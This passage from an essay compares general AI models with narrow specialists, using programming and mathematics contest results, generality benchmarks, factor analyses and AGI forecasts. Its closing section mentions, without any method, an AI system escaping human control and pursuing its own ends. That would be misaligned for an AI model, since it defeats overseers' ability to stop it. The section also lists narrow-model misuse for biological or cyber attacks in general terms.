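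This method supports the old argument better than weight merging does. Engineers can join specialists into one model and lose very little on the specialists' own tests, at least when the specialists share an ancestor. But here too the ancestor was already general. Before Liang and colleagues combined anything, their student model already averaged 95% of the specialists' scores.

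## When one general model replaces specialists, and when it does not

Coordinators, weight merging and distillation all work best when some of the components are already general. Combining systems may be unnecessary if one broadly trained model overtakes the narrow ones by itself, which has happened in some domains but not in others. The clearest evidence comes from competitive programming and mathematics, where yearly contests supply new problems and a fixed way of scoring them.

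### Programming contests

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) gives secondary-school students six programming problems worth 100 points each. Every problem has subtasks, so a program that is too slow for the hardest inputs can still earn some points. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem, and their best result on each subtask counts.

OpenAI entered the 2024 olympiad with a specialised system called o1-ioi. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how its engineers started from o1, a general model that reasons at length before answering, and trained it further on hard programming problems. They also designed a procedure for choosing what to submit:

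1. The model writes 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. It also writes test inputs, and the system groups together programs that give the same outputs on all of them.
3. A scoring formula ranks the groups. The engineers tuned it on problems from earlier olympiads.
4. The system submits the best program from the best group, starting with the hardest subtask, and stops working on a subtask once it has full marks.

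The system scored 213 points out of 600, in the middle of the field. Fifty programs picked at random would have scored 156 on average, so the procedure added nearly 60 points. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general model, and replaced the procedure with a much simpler rule. It generated about 1,000 programs per problem and submitted the 50 for which o3 had used the most computation. They scored 395.64 points, enough for a gold medal. During training, o3 had learned to do some of what the engineers had built by hand. When a solution was hard to check, it often wrote a second, slow but simple program and compared the two programs' outputs.

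Ratings from simulated contests on Codeforces, a website for competitive programmers, separate the effects:

| System | Rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, with the extra training only | 1807 |
| The same, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| The same, with the full procedure | 2214 |
| o3 | 2724 |

Specialising o1 into o1-ioi added 541 points to its rating, and three quarters of that gain came from choosing among programs rather than from the extra training. The next general model scored another 510 points higher without that selection procedure. But o1-ioi was a specialised version of an older general model, not a narrow system in the sense of the old argument, and the newer model that beat it had gone through much more training.

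In 2025 OpenAI did not train a model for the olympiad. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* (2025) reports that a group of general models, with a simple program for selecting answers, beat all but five of the 330 human contestants. In September, general models solved all 12 problems at the world finals for university teams, one more than the best human team. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, who wrote that the company had not trained any model specifically for that contest.

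The AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan are even harder. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), OpenAI's models were not good enough in 2025 to enter the division that requires exact solutions. A year later, an OpenAI system solved all five problems in that division, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) describes the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a little software around it.

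### What specialised training still buys

Developers who don't have the best general model can still gain a lot from specialising the one they have. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, fine-tuned two NVIDIA models on solutions to contest problems. These are average scores on the 2025 olympiad when each model had one attempt:

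| Model | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 21.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, specialised | 48.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 45.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, specialised | 50.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the source of the solutions | 55.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.0 |

The specialised Nano beat the general Ultra, although Ultra uses 18 times as many weights to produce each token. That is a strong reason for a company that wants to solve contest problems cheaply to use a specialist. But both specialists learned from a general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and neither matched its score on this test. GLM-5.2, another general model, scored more than 15 points higher than both specialists. Specialising also improved Ultra much less than Nano, partly because Ultra was better to begin with and partly because it got less training.

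The largest gains came from letting the specialists try again. In each of five rounds, the system submitted ten programs that were as different as possible and used their scores to write the next ten. This raised the specialised Ultra's score from 304 points to 502. A selection procedure can also raise the score of a model that nobody has specialised. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used one to bring the general model gpt-oss-120b to a gold-medal score on the same problems.

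Ficek and colleagues then adapted Ultra to the 2026 olympiad and ran it during the contest, with the same limits on time, submissions and internet access as the students. It scored 535.4 points, and the best student scored 498.27. General models soon scored higher than this specialised system. In Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), a benchmark updated in November, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on three years of olympiad problems, including the 2026 problems, which came out after the developers had trained these models. The results are not directly comparable, because the general models did not work under contest conditions. In one respect their task was harder, since they saw no scores until they had handed in a final program for each problem.

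### From olympiad mathematics to open problems

In mathematics, more specialised systems came first. In 2024 Google DeepMind entered two programs for the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof worked in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It searched for proofs and trained on each one that passed the check, which prepared it for harder problems. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a program that reasons about geometry by fixed rules. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), people first had to translate the problems into formal language. AlphaGeometry 2 then solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds, while AlphaProof took up to three days on some of the others. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 of 42 points, one short of gold.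 The two unsolved problems were both in combinatorics.

A year later Google DeepMind used a version of its general model Gemini. It read the problems in ordinary English, finished within the students' limit of 4.5 hours and scored 35 points, enough for gold. It was not purely general either, because Google DeepMind gave it extra training on mathematical reasoning, a collection of good solutions to consult and some hints about olympiad problems (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). OpenAI's gold-medal model from the same summer is better evidence of generality, because the company used it unmodified in the programming olympiad a few weeks later.

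Olympiad scores can no longer separate general models from specialist ones. An investor gave the 2026 problems to four models and reported full marks for all of them, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026). Three came from developers of general models and one from Axiom Math, a start-up that specialises in mathematics.

Research problems leave more room for a general model to outperform a specialist. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The company described it as a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. The proof uses ideas from algebraic number theory, which studies extensions of the whole numbers, to build arrangements of points. A system built only for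 geometry, such as AlphaGeometry, would probably have lacked those ideas. In October an unreleased OpenAI model produced 722 mathematics manuscripts after working on roughly 4,000 problems. Most results took about three hours of the kind of computing that ChatGPT Pro provides, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

Breadth itself may not have produced these results, because general models also get the most money, chips and research effort. Nobody has published a comparison with an equally expensive model trained on mathematics alone.

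### Chess, proteins, storms and robots

General models have not replaced chess engines. Stockfish can examine millions of positions a second on an ordinary computer, and it cannot make an illegal move because the rules of chess are built into the program. A language model has to produce many tokens to work through a few moves. Even if a general model learned to play as well as Stockfish, it would still make sense for it to call Stockfish, just as people who can multiply large numbers in their heads still use calculators.

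Protein structure prediction is a similar case. Text contains little of the information needed to predict where a molecule's atoms lie, so training a chatbot on more text is unlikely to make it a substitute for AlphaFold 3. A general model can instead run AlphaFold and help a biologist interpret the result.

Google DeepMind's hurricane model, published in *Nature* in August 2026, is now among the US National Hurricane Center's best tools. Its three-day forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, according to *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, 2026). The comparison is with other weather models, so it doesn't show that the hurricane model outperforms a language model. But the task suits a specialist because the input consists of measurements of the atmosphere, there are decades of records to learn from, and there is a clear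 way to score each forecast.

It is less clear whether general models can replace specialists in robotics. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general language models control of a simulated humanoid in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes across ten tasks. That is impressive for a language model, but few factories would accept a robot that fails so often.

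### When skills carry over

A broad model has an advantage over specialists when training on one task improves its performance on another, an effect called transfer. Transfer is hard to measure in the leading language models because outsiders rarely know what went into their training. Robots allow cleaner experiments, since researchers can train the same network with and without data from other robots.

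In *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), the Open X-Embodiment Collaboration trained networks on pooled data from 22 types of robot. For robots with little data of their own, one such network succeeded about 50% more often on average than the methods their own laboratories had developed. For robots that already had plenty of data, the same network did no better than one trained on that robot alone, apparently because it was too small to learn from all the data. A much larger network did benefit from the pooled data. On skills that appeared only in another robot's data, it succeeded about three times as often as a version trained without the pooled data.

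Video games show the same effect. In *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024), the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind trained agents to follow instructions such as "chop down the tree" in several commercial games. The agent trained on all the games did better than agents trained on only one. Agents tested in a game they had not trained on did nearly as well, on average, as agents trained only on that game.

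These experiments suggest that transfer helps most when the tasks share some structure, the specialist is short of data and the general model is large enough. Most games require an agent to recognise objects and move around, and a robot arm can learn something about grasping from another arm. Chess has little in common with these tasks, and a chess engine can generate as many practice games as it needs. Transfer can also be negative, as when Chang and colleagues' science specialist lost most of its ability to find the right place to click on a screen.

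### The price argument

Tomašev and colleagues expect high prices to keep the best models out of most jobs. They think specialist models may remain in use even if the best models become much cheaper, because a custom model may still cost slightly less.

Whether a slightly lower price is enough depends on how often someone will use the specialist. If it costs *F* to build, and each task costs *g* with the general model and *s* with the specialist, it pays for itself after

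*F*/(*g* − *s*)

tasks. Suppose a specialist costs $50,000 to build and does for 2 cents what a general model does for 10. It breaks even after 625,000 tasks. If the general model's price then falls to 3 cents, the specialist still costs less per task, but it needs 5 million tasks to break even, and a better general model may come out before it gets there.

The cost of mistakes can matter more than the price per task. Suppose the general model fails 1% of the time, the specialist fails 3% of the time and each failure costs $5 to fix. At the original prices of 10 cents and 2 cents per task, the total cost per task averages 10 + 5 = 15 cents for the general model and 2 + 15 = 17 cents for the specialist. The specialist is cheaper overall if each failure costs less than $4. A specialist can also be both cheaper and more reliable, as Stockfish is at chess.

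Prices on Vals AI's olympiad benchmark give buyers a reason to avoid the most expensive model, but the cheap alternative is often a smaller general model rather than a specialist. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score at $6.50 per test, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.89% at $1.26. The smaller GPT-6 Luna scored 55.56% at $0.20, while GPT-5.3 Codex, an older model specialised in programming, scored 53.83% at $2.68. The specialised Nano shows that a small specialist can also be good value, at least until the next generation of small general models arrives.

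Most tasks don't justify the cost of building a narrow system, which undermines the old argument's first premise, that each task has or will have one. Specialists are worth building for tasks that people repeat millions of times, such as filtering spam, or where accuracy is very valuable, such as forecasting hurricanes. But a company that needs to reconcile two badly kept spreadsheets once will ask a general model, because nobody could recover the cost of building a system for that job.

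### Two forecasts that specialists would win

A 2023 essay on "modular AI" predicted that combined specialists would beat generalist systems in the near term, and that the first systems to look like AGI would quite likely consist of a coordinator and its specialists. Its examples came from ChatGPT, which at the time made mistakes when adding large numbers and played illegal chess moves. Connecting it to the mathematics program Wolfram Alpha could fix the first problem, and connecting it to the chess program Stockfish could fix the second. The essay also expected companies to rent one another's specialists instead of training their own.

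The essay's main prediction was wrong. Two years later, general models won gold medals at the mathematical olympiad without any tools, as Willison notes, and the most capable systems of 2026 are built around single general models. The essay allowed that expertise in one field might transfer to others, but it did not predict that this would outweigh the efficiency of specialists. It correctly predicted that general models would keep using tools. OpenAI's models ran their own code at the programming finals in 2025, and Stockfish is still the tool for chess. Sakana AI's Fugu does rent other companies' models, but those models are general.

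*AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, an entry for an essay prize on the future of AI, offered a bet that 1,000 different narrow networks would outperform a single AGI at any real business or military objective, given equal data, computing power and memory. It also predicted that people would prove they could build AGI but not bother to use it, because it would not improve performance.

Nobody has run that comparison, but Yadav and colleagues' language experiment is similar on a small scale. The seven specialists beat the one jointly trained model by less than a point, but they needed seven times the memory, and each had started from the same broadly trained model. Using specialists also requires someone to have already divided the objective into tasks and trained a network for each. General models are most useful before anyone has done that, which may be why developers have kept building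 them.

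## How generality is measured and how far it has advanced

The old argument's third premise is that joining narrow systems produces a general one. Whether it does depends partly on how one measures generality, and most measures start from scores on separate skills. Suppose system A scores 90 on mathematics and 10 on law, while system B scores 10 and 90. Each averages 50. A router that always picks the better system for each question scores 90 on both subjects, which raises the average by 40 points even though neither system has improved.

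That gain comes entirely from covering more kinds of question. A tax dispute might need legal reasoning and calculation in the same step, with no clean way to separate them. If the scores are independent chances of getting each part right, A solves such a task 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of the time, and so does B. The router must send the whole task to one of them, so it also succeeds 9% of the time. A single model with 90 on both skills would succeed 81% of the time, yet it and the router would score the same on a test made up of separate mathematics and law questions.

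An average can also hide a missing ability. A system that scores 90 on nine abilities and 0 on a tenth has the same average, 81, as a system that scores 81 on all ten. If the 0 is for remembering anything from one day to the next, the first system would struggle in most jobs.

### Ability profiles and levels

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, count an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of data on how people's test scores go together. It divides intelligence into broad abilities, each made up of narrower ones. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and gave each a tenth of the total, so 100% means AGI:

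| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

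GPT-5's scores on individual abilities are more informative than its total of 57%. It got full marks in mathematics and none for learning something new and keeping it. Hendrycks and colleagues test the abilities separately because a system can often complete a general task by using a strong ability to make up for a weak one. They leave out physical skills and professional know-how, so a system could score 100% without being able to do any particular job. GPT-5 is well behind the models of late 2026, so its total does not represent the current state of the art.

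Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the plain average because it lets excellence in one ability pay for the absence of another. He replaces it with a family of averages,

((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*)/*n*)^(1/*p*),

where the *s* are the scores and *p* sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At *p* = 1 this is the plain average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more, and at the extreme only the lowest score counts. The system with nine 90s and a zero gets 81 at *p* = 1 and 73 at *p* = ½. At *p* = 0, where the formula becomes the geometric mean, it gets 0. Ten scores of 81 give 81 every time.

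Fourati averages the results from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1, which gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%. (He starts from 58% for GPT-5, slightly above the 57% in the table.) The criticism is sound, but the 24% depends heavily on an arbitrary constant. A true zero would make GPT-5's geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny number. His reported geometric mean of 16% matches a floor of one millionth of full marks, but a floor of one hundredth would raise it to 39%. The measure is therefore better for showing that a profile is uneven than for estimating how far a system is from AGI.

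Neither way of averaging shows whether a system's abilities are integrated. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the ten-ability list with preventing developers from choosing a favourable subset after seeing the results. But it notes that breadth here means covering several domains and doesn't require skills to transfer to new conditions. A router with an excellent specialist for each ability could therefore get a long way towards 100%.

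Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a coarser scale in 2023, which separates how well a system performs from how many tasks it can do. An "emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person, or slightly better. A "competent" one reaches the median of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version. They classed Stockfish as superhuman narrow AI and the ChatGPT of 2023 as emerging general AI. The scale avoids arguments about a single threshold for AGI, though someone still has to choose the tasks. In later Google DeepMind work on superintelligence, Genewein and colleagues also treat machine intelligence as a continuum, with a theoretical ideal called Universal AI at the far end. That ideal also matters in the dispute between LeCun and Hassabis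 below.

### Tests of unfamiliar tasks

The ARC-AGI benchmarks, started by the researcher François Chollet, are meant to measure how a system handles tasks nobody prepared it for, which a list of known abilities can't show. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs them, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

The first two versions consist of visual puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win. This comes closer to testing integration than most benchmarks do, because good planning is useless if the player has guessed the wrong goal. About 500 members of the public tried the games, and people can solve all of them. Scores depend on both finishing and the number of actions used. The baseline is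 the median person who completed each level.

These results come from ARC Prize's leaderboard and, for the first two models, from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*:

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) | ARC-AGI-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | before July | – | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | before July | – | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 | July | 92.5 | 7.78 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.4 | 30.16 |
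| GPT-6 | September | 95.0 | 99.95 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October | 78.1 | 5.81 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 93.8 | 97.72 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 94.2 | 99.09 |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 95.8 | 100.00 |

The best score rose from under 1% to nearly 100% within the year. GPT-5.6 did slightly better than Claude Opus 5 on the puzzles but much worse on the games, so results on the older test were a poor predictor of results on the newer one.

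The software around a model can greatly affect its score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own software, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. GPT-6.2's perfect score also came from a setup of this second kind, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. These scores measure the model and its software together, so comparisons are fair only when the setups match.

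With OpenAI's software, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. The foundation still does not call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people do.

Another reason for caution is that a system built for a test of generality may do well on it without being able to do much else. In the foundation's 2026 contest, entrants built systems that run offline and published how they work. Faisal reports that the winning score on the private version of ARC-AGI-2 rose to 91.25%, from 24.03% the year before, and that the best entry on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%. A high score is better evidence of generality when it comes from GPT-6.2, which also proves theorems and writes software.

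### Putting many tests on one scale

Benchmarks become useless once every good model gets nearly full marks, so a score from 2023 and a score from 2026 often come from different tests. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025, Ho and colleagues stitched the tests together. They gave each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and assumed that the model's score is

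1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known scores. For example, if an easy benchmark has *D* = 0 and a hard one has *D* = 3, both with a slope of 1, a model with *C* = 2 should score 88% on the first and 27% on the second. A newer model that was tested only on the hard benchmark and scored 50% has a capability of 3. The two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, provided enough other models were tested on both benchmarks.

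A single scale cannot show where a system is strong and where it is weak. If mathematics and law are equally hard benchmarks, no value of *C* can predict both of system A's scores, 90 and 10. The best compromise predicts 50 on each. The index would therefore give the same rating to A, B and a system that scores 50 on both. It works well only to the extent that models good at one thing are also good at the others, which is an assumption built into the index. It is more useful for tracking progress. Genewein and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues' estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

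METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI, uses a unit that is easier to picture. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, lets a model try the same ones, and fits a curve that relates success to task length. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. In its simplest form the curve is

success rate = 1/(1 + *t*/*h*),

where *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the horizon. A model with a horizon of 8 hours would succeed on 80% of 2-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. "Eight hours" is thus a measure of difficulty, and says nothing about how long the model itself works.

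In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. By May an early version of Anthropic's Mythos had an 80% success rate on tasks that take people 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The best figure in April was 1.5 hours.

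Two reanalyses have tested how reliable these time horizons are. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the estimates of how long people take to do the tasks. The trend was more dependable than any single horizon. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

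METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, so the horizon measures depth in one field. When METR compared domains in 2025, horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and mathematics. Its next major update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), came in November 2026 and described these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The new tasks include some that are longer and some that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff judged none of them useful, and models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

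The gap probably comes from how developers train models. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. If training is the cause, a model's strengths and weaknesses will depend on what is easy to check as well as on what it has read about.

### Do AI abilities rise and fall together?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman noticed this in 1904 and proposed a single underlying factor, *g*, to explain it. If AI models' scores are correlated in the same way, "general" might describe a real property of the models and not just the number of tests.

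The usual way to check is to look for the weighted sum of test scores that varies most between test-takers, and to ask what share of all the variation it accounts for. If every pair of *k* tests has the same correlation *r*, the share is

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*.

The first principal component of five test scores explains 20% of their variance when the scores are unrelated, 77% when the correlation between them (*r*) is 0.71, and 100% when each score predicts the others perfectly. For people, this share is typically 40% to 60%.

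AI benchmark scores correlate more strongly than that. Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that accounts for 65.6% of the variation in scores, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, got 90%, but with only 19 models and five benchmarks. The existence of a strong common factor is well established, but the exact share means little, because the studies use somewhat different methods and an earlier one with 29 models found three related factors for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling.

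Part of the correlation between skills arises because newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, which would make any two skills look related. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71 and the factor's share from 90% to 77%. Most of the factor remains, and a model that is good for its date at one thing still tends to be good at the rest.

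It is harder to say why models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Models learn from overlapping collections of text, developers aim at known benchmarks, and the companies with the most chips and the best engineers can improve every skill at once. The same problem exists for people's test scores. A century ago, Godfrey Thomson showed that if each test draws on many small abilities, and different tests share some of them, a common factor appears even though no single ability causes it. Ilić and Gignac prefer the term "general achievement" because the benchmarks they studied mostly reward acquired knowledge.

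A common factor would not show that a combined system is integrated, either. Suppose ten companies each sell a router that sends tasks to five separate specialists, and the richer companies have better specialists. Scores on the five skills would be strongly correlated across companies, even though no specialist ever helps another. The factor can also miss a weakness that all systems share. If every model scores zero at storing memories, that test has no variation and drops out of the calculation.

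Krakauer thinks the common factor is weakening as models specialise. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% for the next six months and 64% after that, when models that reason at length appeared. But the last figure comes from four models, which can differ in at most three independent ways, so the largest component would account for at least a third of the variation even if the skills were unrelated. When Krakauer instead added each new model to all the earlier ones, the share stayed above 90%.

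After he subtracted the common factor, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with a mean of −0.24, which he reads as a sign of specialisation. Most of this negative correlation comes from the subtraction itself. If five tests count about equally towards the factor, what is left of each model's scores has to add up to roughly zero, which forces an average correlation near −1/4. The pattern among the pairs is more interesting, because hard mathematics still correlated with hard science, and simple arithmetic problems with programming. There may be two kinds of skill beneath the general one, though the sample is too small to settle it.

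### Is "general intelligence" a useful idea?

Some researchers would drop the term "general intelligence". In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said in an interview that there is no such thing. He argued that human minds are highly specialised, and that people call their own intelligence general because they can't imagine the problems they are unable to solve. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that brains and large AI models can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He pointed out that minds evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess and built airliners.

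LeCun replied that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, and supported his side with a calculation. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, a yes-or-no visual task is a rule that assigns an answer to each of 2^1,000,000 possible inputs, and there are 2^(2^1,000,000) such rules. A brain has around 10¹⁴ connections. At 32 bits per connection, its wiring can take at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) forms. The exponent in the number of rules has more than 300,000 digits, while the exponent in the number of wirings has 16, so brains can carry out only a vanishingly small fraction of the rules.

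LeCun's calculation is correct but proves less than it seems to. It applies equally to every computer that anyone could build, and nearly all the rules it counts are patternless lists of answers that nobody would want to learn. A claim of generality should be judged on the far smaller set of tasks that have some structure and that somebody cares about, and LeCun's numbers don't measure how much of that set a person or a model can handle. Hassabis's argument also has a gap, because we can't infer what a machine will learn with the time and memory it has from what it could compute with unlimited amounts of both.

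In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both now among Genewein's co-authors, gave an exact definition of the universal intelligence that Hassabis set aside. They defined it as an agent's average success over all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. No one can calculate this number for a real system, because those weights are not computable. It works as an ideal to compare real systems with, and by that standard people and GPT-6.2 are both specialised.

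LeCun would rather aim for systems that adapt quickly to new tasks, whether or not they are called general. ARC-AGI-3 is designed to measure something close to that, so the two camps disagree more about the name than about what to test. The old argument doesn't depend on which camp is right, because it only requires systems to be general in the looser sense, which the leading models already meet.

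### Forecasts and the milestones they refer to

The forecasting website Metaculus has asked since 2020 when the first "weakly general" AI system will be announced. To qualify under *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), a single system must pass a version of the Turing test, answer questions about ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics part of the SAT, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play. The system must also be unified and "not simply be cobbled together as a set of sub-systems" for tasks like these. For example, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe what is happening in the game.

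That clause rules out Bundy's switch and probably the router from the start of this section. It would not rule out a student distilled from several specialists, because the student is a single model. A coordinator such as Fugu is harder to classify, since the models it calls could all explain their own outputs.

The median forecast has moved back and forth. It was April 2027 in September 2025, June 2028 in June 2026, and 3 September 2027 in July 2026, when the middle half of the forecasts ran from September 2026 to November 2029. Models improved a great deal during that time, so the date must depend on more than their general ability. Leading models have long been able to handle the exam questions. The remaining uncertainty is whether one system meets the other conditions, and perhaps whether anyone will run all four tests on it.

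Metaculus has a harder question about when the first "general" AI system will arrive, in which the system also has to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. The median forecast was 8 November 2030.

The Forecasting Research Institute's milestone is much broader. Its AGI must outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In April and May 2026, the institute surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record). It asked how likely most of the panel was to agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and when that would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance and the year 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%,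 and the year 2047. The dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so the experts' figures imply about a 40% chance by 2050.

Much of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from the word "every". As with the strictest of Fourati's averages, weakness in one occupation is enough to delay the date, however good AI becomes at the rest. But the institute's definition doesn't rule out cobbling separate systems together. A company could in principle meet it with a router and a specialist system for each occupation, if customers could buy the combination as one product at the right price. A system could therefore meet either definition without meeting the other.

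Some forecasts of AGI don't define it. The last of nine predictions in the *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, is simply "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) asks in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* how anyone will grade it a year later. By the report's own count, two of its ten predictions for the previous year came true, five came partly true and three were wrong.

*80,000 Hours' Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five kinds of expert and finds that every group had brought its dates forward in recent years and that none seems especially reliable. Recent errors have mostly been underestimates of progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were also too slow, and company leaders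 were slightly too optimistic. In the institute's own survey, for example, the median expert expected the best 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and METR's figure for Mythos came within 20 minutes of that before the survey had closed. These errors are a reason to suspect that 2047 and 2050 are too late, though errors about software tasks over a few months are weak evidence of when AI will master the last occupation on the list.

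## Which dangers need generality and which do not

Some dangers do not need a general system, so they fall outside the old argument's fourth premise, that a general system brings dangers its parts did not. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* gives the example of an expert who wants to make a new biological weapon and needs only a model that is very good at biology. The article makes the same point about large-scale cyberattacks and about people without expertise who want to build a dirty bomb. It treats loss of control, in which an AI system pursues its own ends and people can no longer stop it, as a danger that depends on AGI.

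| Danger | What it requires | How much generality |
|---|---|---|
| Biological attack by an expert | Skill in biology and a person who misuses it | One narrow skill |
| Large-scale cyberattacks | Skill in breaking into computers and a person who misuses it | One narrow skill |
| Job losses among translators | Good, cheap translation | One narrow skill |
| Job losses in most office work | A good enough system for most tasks | Coverage |
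| An AI system escaping control | Several skills used together in pursuit of a goal | Integration, or so it seems |

The job losses in the fourth row require only coverage, because a company can replace its translators with one system and its bookkeepers with another. Escape seems to require integration, because the best way past one obstacle depends on what the system knows about the others.

Transformer's case is stronger for experts than for novices. A novice needs a system that can interpret badly worded questions and work out why a step failed, which requires broader abilities than predicting how molecules behave. Combining systems can therefore worsen even a danger that comes from a narrow system. Few people can use a specialist biology model, but many more could if a general model ran it for them and explained the results.

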